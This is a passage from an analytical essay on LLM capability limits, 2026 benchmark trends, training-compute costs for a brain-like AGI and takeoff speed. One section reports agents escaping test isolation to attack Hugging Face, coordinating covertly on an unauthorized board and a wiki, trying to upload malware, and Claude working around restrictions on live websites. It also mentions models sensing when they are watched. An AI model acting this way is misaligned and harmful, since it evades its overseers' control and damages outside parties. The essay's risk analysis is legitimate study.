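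He draws the same conclusion about imitating people. An LLM can imitate someone who knows no category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) or someone who has studied it for a month, because its training data contains writing by both. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would extend to years spent building an entirely new field. Longer context windows (the text an LLM can take into account at once) and better notes would not fix this. He points out that no system of scratchpads would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

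Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, often speaks of a coming "country of geniuses in a data center". Byrnes asks what would happen if somebody sealed such a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but LLMs with frozen weights would not, because they could not keep building new concepts on the ones they had just invented.

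But developers can change the weights. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published a way to turn a document almost instantly into a small update to an LLM's weights. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Byrnes in early 2026 for *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, proposed a program that takes notes on an agent's work and starts another training run every few days. Byrnes does not think Sakana's method amounts to what he calls real continual learning. If another method did, he says, the learning would come from the code that updates the weights, and his argument about imitation would not apply to it.

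That reply is a significant concession, because an LLM that learned continually would usually still count as an LLM under the sorting rule in the previous section. Byrnes has an argument against the present recipe, in which developers train a model, freeze it and release it. He also doubts that anyone will manage open-ended learning with LLMs, but he has no comparable argument for that.

### Objections to counting bits

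Byrnes's July 2026 essay on RL drew many objections. One commenter pointed out that some bits of information matter far more than others. An LLM absorbs an enormous amount of information like which pastry a certain bakery sells, but forgetting it would make the model no less dangerous. A better general method of reasoning might take very few bits, just as a complete RL training program fits into about 500 lines of code. Byrnes accepted the distinction. He had claimed in a heading that an hour of RL computation contributes far less to "LLM capabilities" than an hour of imitation, and he changed the heading to say that RL conveys far less "information content".

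Another commenter asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their training computation on RL if it is so inefficient. (The one-fifth is a guess, since the companies don't publish the figure.) A sensible company would shift computation between methods until a little more of either produced the same improvement, so at the margin RL must be worth about as much as pretraining. Byrnes answered that RL makes a small change that companies badly want and can't get more efficiently another way. Both can be right, because Byrnes is describing how much each method has contributed in total, and the commenter is describing how much a little more of each would add.

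Companies may also use the term RL for training in which a person gives a model hints until it solves a problem. They then delete the hints from the record and train the model on what remains. This teaches the model far more than one bit per attempt, and the commenter who raised the possibility thought such methods could easily change the calculation by more than a factor of ten.

RL's share of training will probably grow. Several commenters expect developers to run short of useful human text over the next few years and to rely more on RL and model-generated data. Byrnes notes that AlphaZero needed 72-hour training runs to surpass everything people had worked out about chess and Go over centuries. He contrasts this with RL on LLMs, which has built no comparable body of knowledge. Board games also suit RL unusually well. Nobody in the discussion could say how much RL it would take before an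 LLM stopped being mainly an imitator.

The count of bits is good evidence about where today's LLMs got their abilities, but weaker evidence about how far those abilities will go. An OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years makes a similar judgement in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher once expected language models to mature into another bounded technology. The researcher grants the critics' main points, that LLMs need extraordinary amounts of data and learn only superficially once in use, but no longer believes that these defects do much to limit the risk.

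### What LLMs did in 2026

The best-known measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave models the same tasks. The horizon measures how long people take, not how long the model works. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people about five hours, so no one could rely on it for jobs of that length.

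In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so if the trend held until late 2027, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

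Individual horizon figures are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already raised the horizon from about five hours to about twelve. But the twelve-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's old test contained few tasks that long. Her January forecast was close to November's figure of 27 hours, though the change of tasks makes the match hard to interpret.

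The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

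Most of METR's tasks involve software, so evidence from other kinds of work is useful. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

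The most striking results are in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in the same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

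LLMs did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The article attributes this to RL working best where a computer can check the answer. RL is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, the article adds, because success may take years to confirm.

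### What a believer in a ceiling can still accept

LLMs' results in mathematics don't fit a literal ceiling at the ability of a smart human. Barten could still argue, as he did to his commenter, that LLMs as a whole will stay below the level needed for a takeover. The long task horizons and the Remote Labor Index are weaker evidence against that claim, because nobody knows what a takeover requires.

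Byrnes can accept nearly all of it. He expects LLMs to be strongest where they have plenty of human examples and answers can be checked automatically, as in software and mathematics. The Remote Labor Index fits his view a little less well, since its projects have no automatic check. But freelance work closely resembles work that people have already done, and an agent can finish each project without spending a year developing new concepts.

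Byrnes had also discussed AI mathematics in July, before the autumn's results. He argued that when mathematicians study a proof by an LLM, such as the one concerning the unit distance conjecture in geometry, they learn something new roughly as one learns a stranger's name, because they can fit the result into ideas they already have. A teenager learning number theory, by contrast, has to spend years acquiring the ideas. Byrnes thinks LLMs have produced nothing that would demand such an effort from experts. The recent proofs could test this. If an AI created a large new theory in the course of proving these results, and mathematicians need years to absorb it, he will have been wrong about something central.

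Otherwise his view is difficult to test. He admitted in July that he finds it tricky to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will fail to do. In his interview with Shapira, he said that he had never had a strong view on how far LLMs would get with long tasks, and that if forced to guess, he would have predicted less than they can do. His limit has held up in 2026 largely because it ruled out so little, so this is only weak evidence for it.

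In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) restated on 4 December 2026 his main belief, that the brain's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

Byrnes is less sure what this ceiling implies about catastrophe. In July he was confident that LLMs could not wipe out humanity and then develop technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He also leaned towards thinking they could not wipe out humanity even if they didn't have to survive afterwards, but he was less confident of that. He wrote that far more people should be working on the dangers of LLMs. A catastrophe might not require any new science, so even the best-developed argument for a ceiling is compatible with putting the risk from LLMs at 10 or 20 percent.

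### Self-improvement and a slow takeoff

Barten thought that self-improvement would make an AI much more likely to escape control, though he did not think it was necessary. He considered self-improvement hard for LLMs. An agent might rewrite its own tools and prompts, but improving the underlying model requires a new training run, which takes weeks or months and a lot of hardware, and people would have to approve it. He also thought that a lack of data and computing power held LLMs back more than a shortage of researchers did, so adding artificial researchers would not help much.

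For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

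Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR wrote that much of what it had seen could be interpreted in several ways. Still, the result surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

If the estimate is roughly right, research labour was holding LLMs back more than Barten supposed. His point about approval still holds, because people at Anthropic decide when to train a model and pay for the hardware. But this offers little protection, since a company in a race has a strong incentive to approve. He also argued that LLMs could not improve themselves past their ceiling without inventing a new paradigm, which he would count as non-LLM risk. That is reasonable, but it limits the danger from LLMs only if the ceiling exists.

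His expectation of a slow takeoff has held up in one sense, since LLMs have been improving in public for years without passing humans in every domain, but the pace has increased. Greenblatt gave METR's historical doubling time as about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. November's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which means the horizon now grows tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold.

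The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. If so, LLMs could quickly transform software and parts of science while remaining poor at the sort of judgement needed to run a company.

One benefit of a slow takeoff is that people can see it coming, but this depends on which models they know about. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, around Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration is clear once one includes models that the company had been using internally. LLM progress may therefore be gradual and still surprise the public.

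### What the companies intend, and what their agents did

Barten recalled that about five years earlier, people building AGI had implied they would not try to restrict it once it existed, because they thought it futile. They hoped for a benevolent takeover by an AI that shared human values, or that did what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Barten expected any of these takeovers to end in catastrophe, so he was relieved that companies now mostly tried to build AI that would not take over.

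This still seems to describe what the companies want accurately. But by September 2026, the loudest warnings came from people who feared a takeover that nobody had planned. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Carl Franzen, 2026) lists several. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which could happen without anyone losing control of it.

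The events behind these warnings had come to light over the summer. In July 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated while OpenAI tested them on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this covert cooperation before the attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts other cases, in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to exchange messages and tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

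The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them, and METR did not think that most were even trying to steal the answers. Nothing in this suggests hostility to people or a plan to seize power. But the agents pursued their goal by means that their developers had tried to rule out. Barten had asked in his post whether an LLM agent could stay off course over many steps when no user was trying to make it, and here hundreds of agents did so together. Whether more RL would make such behaviour worse depends on how training shapes goals, which a later section covers.

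In October Anthropic published a review of its own evaluations and internal use. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These events, which many people call loss-of-control incidents, fall well short of loss of control as defined in the first section, where humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI. Anthropic withdrew its models' internet access, and OpenAI's agents gained no lasting control over anything either. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who take the most alarmed view of the summer's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, repeat a description of several secret "civilizations" of agents that arose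 and vanished one after another.

The delays are harder to dismiss. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and attacking other companies in July, OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and the full extent emerged in August. People can't stop activity they don't know about, even if they have the power to stop the system.

These incidents should raise estimates of how often capable agents will break rules and cooperate to do so. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents could keep control while people tried hard to shut them down, because none of the agents faced such an effort. Better testing may not settle this. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models increasingly recognize when people might be watching or controlling them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if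 they were free.

### Removing the safety measures

Barten's last reason, which was more of a hope, was that fine-tuning an ordinary LLM (giving the finished model a little extra training) might not be enough to make it seek power. A bad actor might have to repeat all of pretraining with rewards designed for takeover, which only rich organizations such as armed forces could do. Barten used to worry that safety work would be pointless in a world with many AI developers, because someone would run a powerful AI without it. LLMs made him more optimistic because they imitate people more than they think independently.

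The count of bits that supports a ceiling weakens Byrnes's argument here. If most of an LLM's knowledge comes from pretraining, and a comparatively small amount of later training decides how the model uses it, then changing the model's behaviour should take little computation. One commenter on LLM training argued that building up a rich set of concepts takes the vast majority of the computation, and that steering a model that already has them takes far less. Byrnes also observes that comparatively little RL has been enough to cause obvious misbehaviour in LLMs, even though nobody was trying to cause it. Someone who was trying could presumably do so with modest resources.

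That person would first need the weights. While a few companies keep the weights of the strongest models private, only those companies and anyone who steals from them can retrain the models at will. Barten's hope therefore depends on the companies' security and on how capable freely downloadable models become, and little on the imitative character of LLMs. Protecting the weights would not have helped in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the best-resourced companies in the field and no outsider had tampered with them.

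## Estimating how much computing power it would need

The cost of a training run affects who could build a non-LLM system and whether anybody would notice. If the run costs about as much as a new car, a university group or a few friends with savings could pay for it, and it would look like thousands of other jobs to the company renting them the chips. If it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the builders need investors, a large data centre and enough electricity to run it, all of which leave traces.

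Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody can measure what a method that hasn't been invented yet would need, so most estimates start from the human brain.

### A childhood's worth of computation

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the standard reference for the funder Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. The method that Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, trusts most multiplies three quantities:

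- the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵)
- how often a signal, or spike, passes through each one (0.1 to 1 times a second)
- the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of one such signal (1 to 100 FLOP)

The product is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

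These figures are for running a brain. To estimate the cost of training one, forecasters multiply by the length of a childhood. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Counting only waking hours gives about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The "lifetime" figure is therefore usually between 10²³ and 10²⁴, well below what GPT-4 used. But Carlsmith's full range gives 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵.

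Ajeya Cotra used the same idea in a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, calling it the "lifetime anchor". It was one of several biological comparisons in the forecast, and Cotra gave it only 5 percent of the weight. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra's median estimate for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, which allows for human inventions usually being less efficient than their natural counterparts.

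The lifetime figure may be too low because it leaves out the computation evolution did over hundreds of millions of years to shape the structure of a baby's brain. When a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raised this, another replied that evolution was such a wasteful search that it deserved less weight than a lifetime, though still some. Byrnes thinks a small team could rediscover by trial and error whatever evolution built in.

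The ratio of training computation to running computation is also suspiciously low. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the analyst Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes admits he has no good explanation except that the algorithms are different.

### Byrnes's lower figure

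Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm could reach human level, from a random start, with 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-4 used. Spread over 20 years, that is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Byrnes explained his reasons in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He uses the lower count of synapses because he thinks the higher one comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that assumed every brain cell has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also assumes 1 FLOP per signal. He thinks programmers who understood the brain's method could reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 by not simulating brain cells at all. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. The comparison makes some reduction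 plausible, but Byrnes says he is giving no justification for a factor as large as 100.

Byrnes concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper limit for running a human-level AGI. This is roughly the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card (GPU). He gave a 75 percent probability that one such card would be enough, once researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, or 3,000 times more, although he suspects that many of the forecasters were picturing a bigger LLM.

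Training the system on one gaming card would be much harder than running it on one. At the card's top speed, a training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take more than seven years. Byrnes says somebody with a single card might need "many months", which assumes a smaller run. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and finish in a couple of weeks.

Counting operations also ignores memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a gaming card reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas activity in the brain is sparse. Byrnes had estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized some 9,000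 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold that much. For this reason, Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs. Renting 1,000 H100s for two months would cost about $3 million, so a small company could afford the training even if Cannell is right.

### What a training run would cost

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in practice. The calculation for Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP is as follows.

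1. Ten chips do 4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.
2. Dividing 2 × 10²² by this gives 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.
3. Ten chips running for 58 days use about 13,900 chip-hours.
4. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $28,000.

The ten chips would draw about 7 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. In the table, the speed and price per chip stay the same and only the amount of computation changes.

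| Assumption | FLOP | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | $28,000 | 10 |
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ per second | 6 × 10²² | $88,000 | 32 |
| 20 years at 10¹⁵ per second (Carlsmith) | 6 × 10²³ | $880,000 | 320 |
| 20 years at 10¹⁷ per second (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²⁵ | $88 million | 32,000 |
| Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | $14 billion | 5 million |

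Uncertainty about the price of computing power matters far less than uncertainty about how much is needed. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, "perhaps roughly" a human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the rates in the table, it would cost $417,000, about twice the commenter's 2025 estimate. Chips at $3 an hour would raise Byrnes's figure from $28,000 to $42,000. Neither price difference affects who could afford the run, but moving from Carlsmith's best guess to the top of his range does.

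A whole project would also cost much more than one successful run, because researchers working on a new method would fail many times first, and some failures might appear only at full size. A hundred full runs at Byrnes's figure would cost $2.8 million, which a start-up could raise, but they would take 16 years on ten chips. A group that needed that many attempts would have to rent hundreds of chips or find its mistakes in much smaller experiments.

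### Whether early versions would be wasteful

The lifetime figure is for a method as efficient as the brain. Ryan Greenblatt, in a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that the first working version would be much less efficient. He expects researchers to go through a stage when their system needs perhaps 1,000 times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, even though it is already better than people at some specific tasks. He expects somebody to make up for this inefficiency by using a much bigger cluster, and to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

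If a brain performs 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, a system 1,000 times less efficient would need 3 × 10²⁶. At the rates above, that would cost about $420 million and take 150,000 chips 58 days. Only a few organisations could do it, and many people would know about the data centre, even if they didn't know what it was training.

Byrnes considered a similar possibility in 2023, when he listed ways his estimate might be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and would use brute force instead. But he doubts that the first AGI has to appear on one of the world's biggest clusters. People run far more experiments on small machines than on large ones, and a university group that found a much better method might develop it to human level on the hardware it had, because running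 a new algorithm across 100,000 chips is itself a difficult engineering job.

This argument was more convincing when few rich organisations were interested in anything but LLMs. Ineffable Intelligence now has over a billion dollars and an agreement to use Google's data centres, and AMI Labs has similar funding. If a new method works at all at small scale and its inventors publish it, as researchers in this field usually do, somebody will try it with much more hardware. A small group would reach human level first only if it kept the method secret, or if the method went from useless to efficient in very few steps. Byrnes expects few steps, for reasons that concern the speed of takeoff.

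The large cluster's advantage would be temporary, and the time needed to close a 1,000-fold gap would depend on how fast the method improved. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 13 years. Language models have improved faster. An influential study by Ho and colleagues found that the computation they need to reach a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, which would close the gap in a little over six years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, found a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for models released from 2023 to 2025, which would close the gap in about two years. A commenter on the paper objected that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 and Grok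 3, two models whose developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. But Greenblatt is describing that kind of model, so the fastest rate may be the most relevant here.

### Where LLM efficiency came from

We could learn little about a new paradigm from the rates for LLMs if most of the improvement came from something specific to LLMs. Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that it did, and he wrote the essay partly because of Greenblatt's comment. Greenblatt's period of waste requires a long series of improvements that take years to find and together amount to a factor of 1,000. Byrnes instead leans towards thinking that people get close to the limit of a given method quite quickly.

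His simplest evidence is nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 8 times from better training data
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
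- 2.5 times from running the same calculations more efficiently on the chips

On this account, seven years of work by a huge field improved the learning algorithm only about fivefold. Data made a bigger difference, but Byrnes does not expect brain-like AGI to depend on a collection of human text the way language models do.

The breakdown is a guess, and others would fit the same total. Byrnes says he has never trained an LLM. He also raised his estimate of the gain from learning algorithms since the transformer from 3–5 times to 10 times after readers commented on his first version. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* thought he should also have counted RL as an efficiency gain, since it lets a small model match a much larger one with only pretraining. If that is right, the gains from algorithms were much larger, and LLMs did go through something like the wasteful period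 that Greenblatt describes.

Byrnes took many of his figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of what produced the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team removed one modern component at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10. Even with estimates from other studies added, the total reduction for small models was less than a factor of 100.

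Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to the amount of computation typically used to train a notable model in 2023, and estimated a reduction of several hundred times. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale, made up 88 percent of the improvement they could account for (measured in logarithms). They conclude that organisations with more hardware have gained more from new algorithms.

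This could make AGI harder for a group with few chips to develop, because if good ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, the group may discard the one that matters. But "small" in this study means about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 now does in 25 seconds. Ten H100s reach 10²⁰ FLOP in seven hours. The 2023 budget, at which the transformer's advantage becomes so large, is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than Byrnes's whole training run. The study is therefore much better evidence against an AGI that someone develops on a laptop than against one that needs ten good chips for two months.

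The larger figures are also extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues note that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their employers kept adding chips. With a fixed amount of hardware, they might have found algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

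The method used before the transformer was very wasteful, as Greenblatt would expect. But a single new design, the transformer, removed most of the waste, and the many small improvements that followed mattered much less, which supports the other side. If the next paradigm develops the same way, the period in which it needs large clusters could end suddenly.

### Whether learning from less data saves computation

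A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, argues that most known ways of learning from less data use more computation, so some people are wrong to take this difference as a sign that a method needing far less computation must exist.

Part of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent over 15 years learning about roads, objects and other people. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised objects such as ladders and monsters, players took more than 20 minutes.

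The essay argues that the rest of the gap comes largely from techniques that need a lot of computing power. EfficientZero V2, a program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, beat the human average on a set of Atari games after two hours of play. It did this by simulating many possible futures before each move and repeatedly reanalysing its old games. The brain is also very large, with about 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks generally need less data. The essay concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times more computing power than the best gaming GPU can provide, though the finished system might run on one.

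The essay's point about size is weaker than the others. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2* calculated from published LLM results that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about 10, whereas the gap to be explained is a factor of 1,000 to a million. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes but does not demonstrate a way to save both data and computation. The idea is to train a far oversized network with very large adjustments at each step, so that it performs badly until near the end and then settles on a solution that generalizes well.

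Byrnes replied that his estimate does not depend much on data, since he bases it on how much computing the brain seems to do. He also noted that more than 99 percent of the information reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent, so the quantity of sensory data cannot easily explain human ability. His reply is fair, so the essay removes one argument that AGI would need little computing power but does not refute the calculation from synapses.

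An ordinary start-up could afford the minimum computing power given in the essay, which is a thousand times what a gaming card like the RTX 4090 can do in a year. One year on that card comes to about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the minimum is about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $3.6 million at the rates used above, though the true requirement could be far higher than the minimum.

### Dividing up the probability

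One reasonable forecast for the first non-LLM system to reach AGI gives a 15 percent chance that its training run uses less than 10²³ FLOP (up to about $140,000), 35 percent that it uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ (up to $14 million) and 50 percent that it uses more. The 15 percent is well above zero because the calculation from the brain is plausible enough to take seriously. It is not higher because Byrnes's budget assumes both a low estimate of the brain's computing and a first version about as efficient as the brain. Someone who finds Greenblatt's objection decisive might cut the 15 percent to 5, and someone who shares Byrnes's view of the cortex might raise it to 50.

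The middle range deserves more attention than it usually gets. A company with $14 million has far more resources than a few people in a basement, but it could train such a system on a few thousand rented chips for a small fraction of what the leading LLM companies spend. Regulators who watch only for the largest training runs would miss this one.

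## Estimating how fast it would pass human ability

A training run that regulators miss is less dangerous if the system then takes ten years to surpass people, because others will have time to notice it and respond. The period to estimate starts when a non-LLM system first does something that makes outsiders think it could lead to AGI, and ends when the system reaches ASI. Informed guesses range from less than a week to about a decade.

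### Two routes to a sharp takeoff

Much of the debate uses a relation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the book, explains it in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is improving. O is optimization power, the effort put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve the system further. Progress speeds up if O rises or R falls, so either change could cause a sharp takeoff.

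Self-improvement raises O. Once an AI can do AI research, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, but whether this leads to an explosion still depends on R. Suppose that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, so O = cI, and that recalcitrance follows R = rIᵇ, where c, r and b are constants. Then

dI/dt = (c/r) I¹⁻ᵇ.

If b is 0, improvement never gets harder, and intelligence grows exponentially. If b is 1, the growing difficulty cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, even if the AI does all its own research. If b is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, and growth is faster than exponential.

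Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff because he thinks R will be low. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that AI is hard to improve today because researchers are using the wrong paradigm. Once someone finds the right one, he expects the remaining work to be easy enough that an ordinary number of human researchers could reach ASI.

Scott Alexander contrasts the same two routes in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about Tom Davidson's forecasting model. One graph shows AI speeding up AI research a little at first and later doing nearly all of it. Another shows a single insight turning "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into real intelligence, with no gradual progress in between.

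The two routes require different evidence. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is evidence about O, and it applies to a non-LLM system only if someone uses LLM agents to work on it. The finding provides very little evidence about R for a method nobody has found yet.

Bostrom's relation can't produce a forecast by itself, because nobody has a unit for intelligence. It can also make extra effort look more effective than it is. Grace compared government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several measures of technical progress and found surprisingly little connection.

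### Insights or accumulated content

The statistician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he based his ideas about it on a theory of how brain cells work together. His machine was somewhat brain-like, as Byrnes's is, but he did not expect it to be small.

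Robin Hanson challenged the word "unquestionably" in the 2008 exchange collected by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He asked why the same argument doesn't apply to every tool that helps people make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who planned to use computers to build tools that would help people build further tools faster. Engelbart's group invented the mouse but did not outgrow the rest of the economy.

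A calculation in Grace's guide shows why most such loops are weak. If Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching the web and the company makes search 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google's search engine was far from what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point at which a system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, LLM companies are much closer to it.

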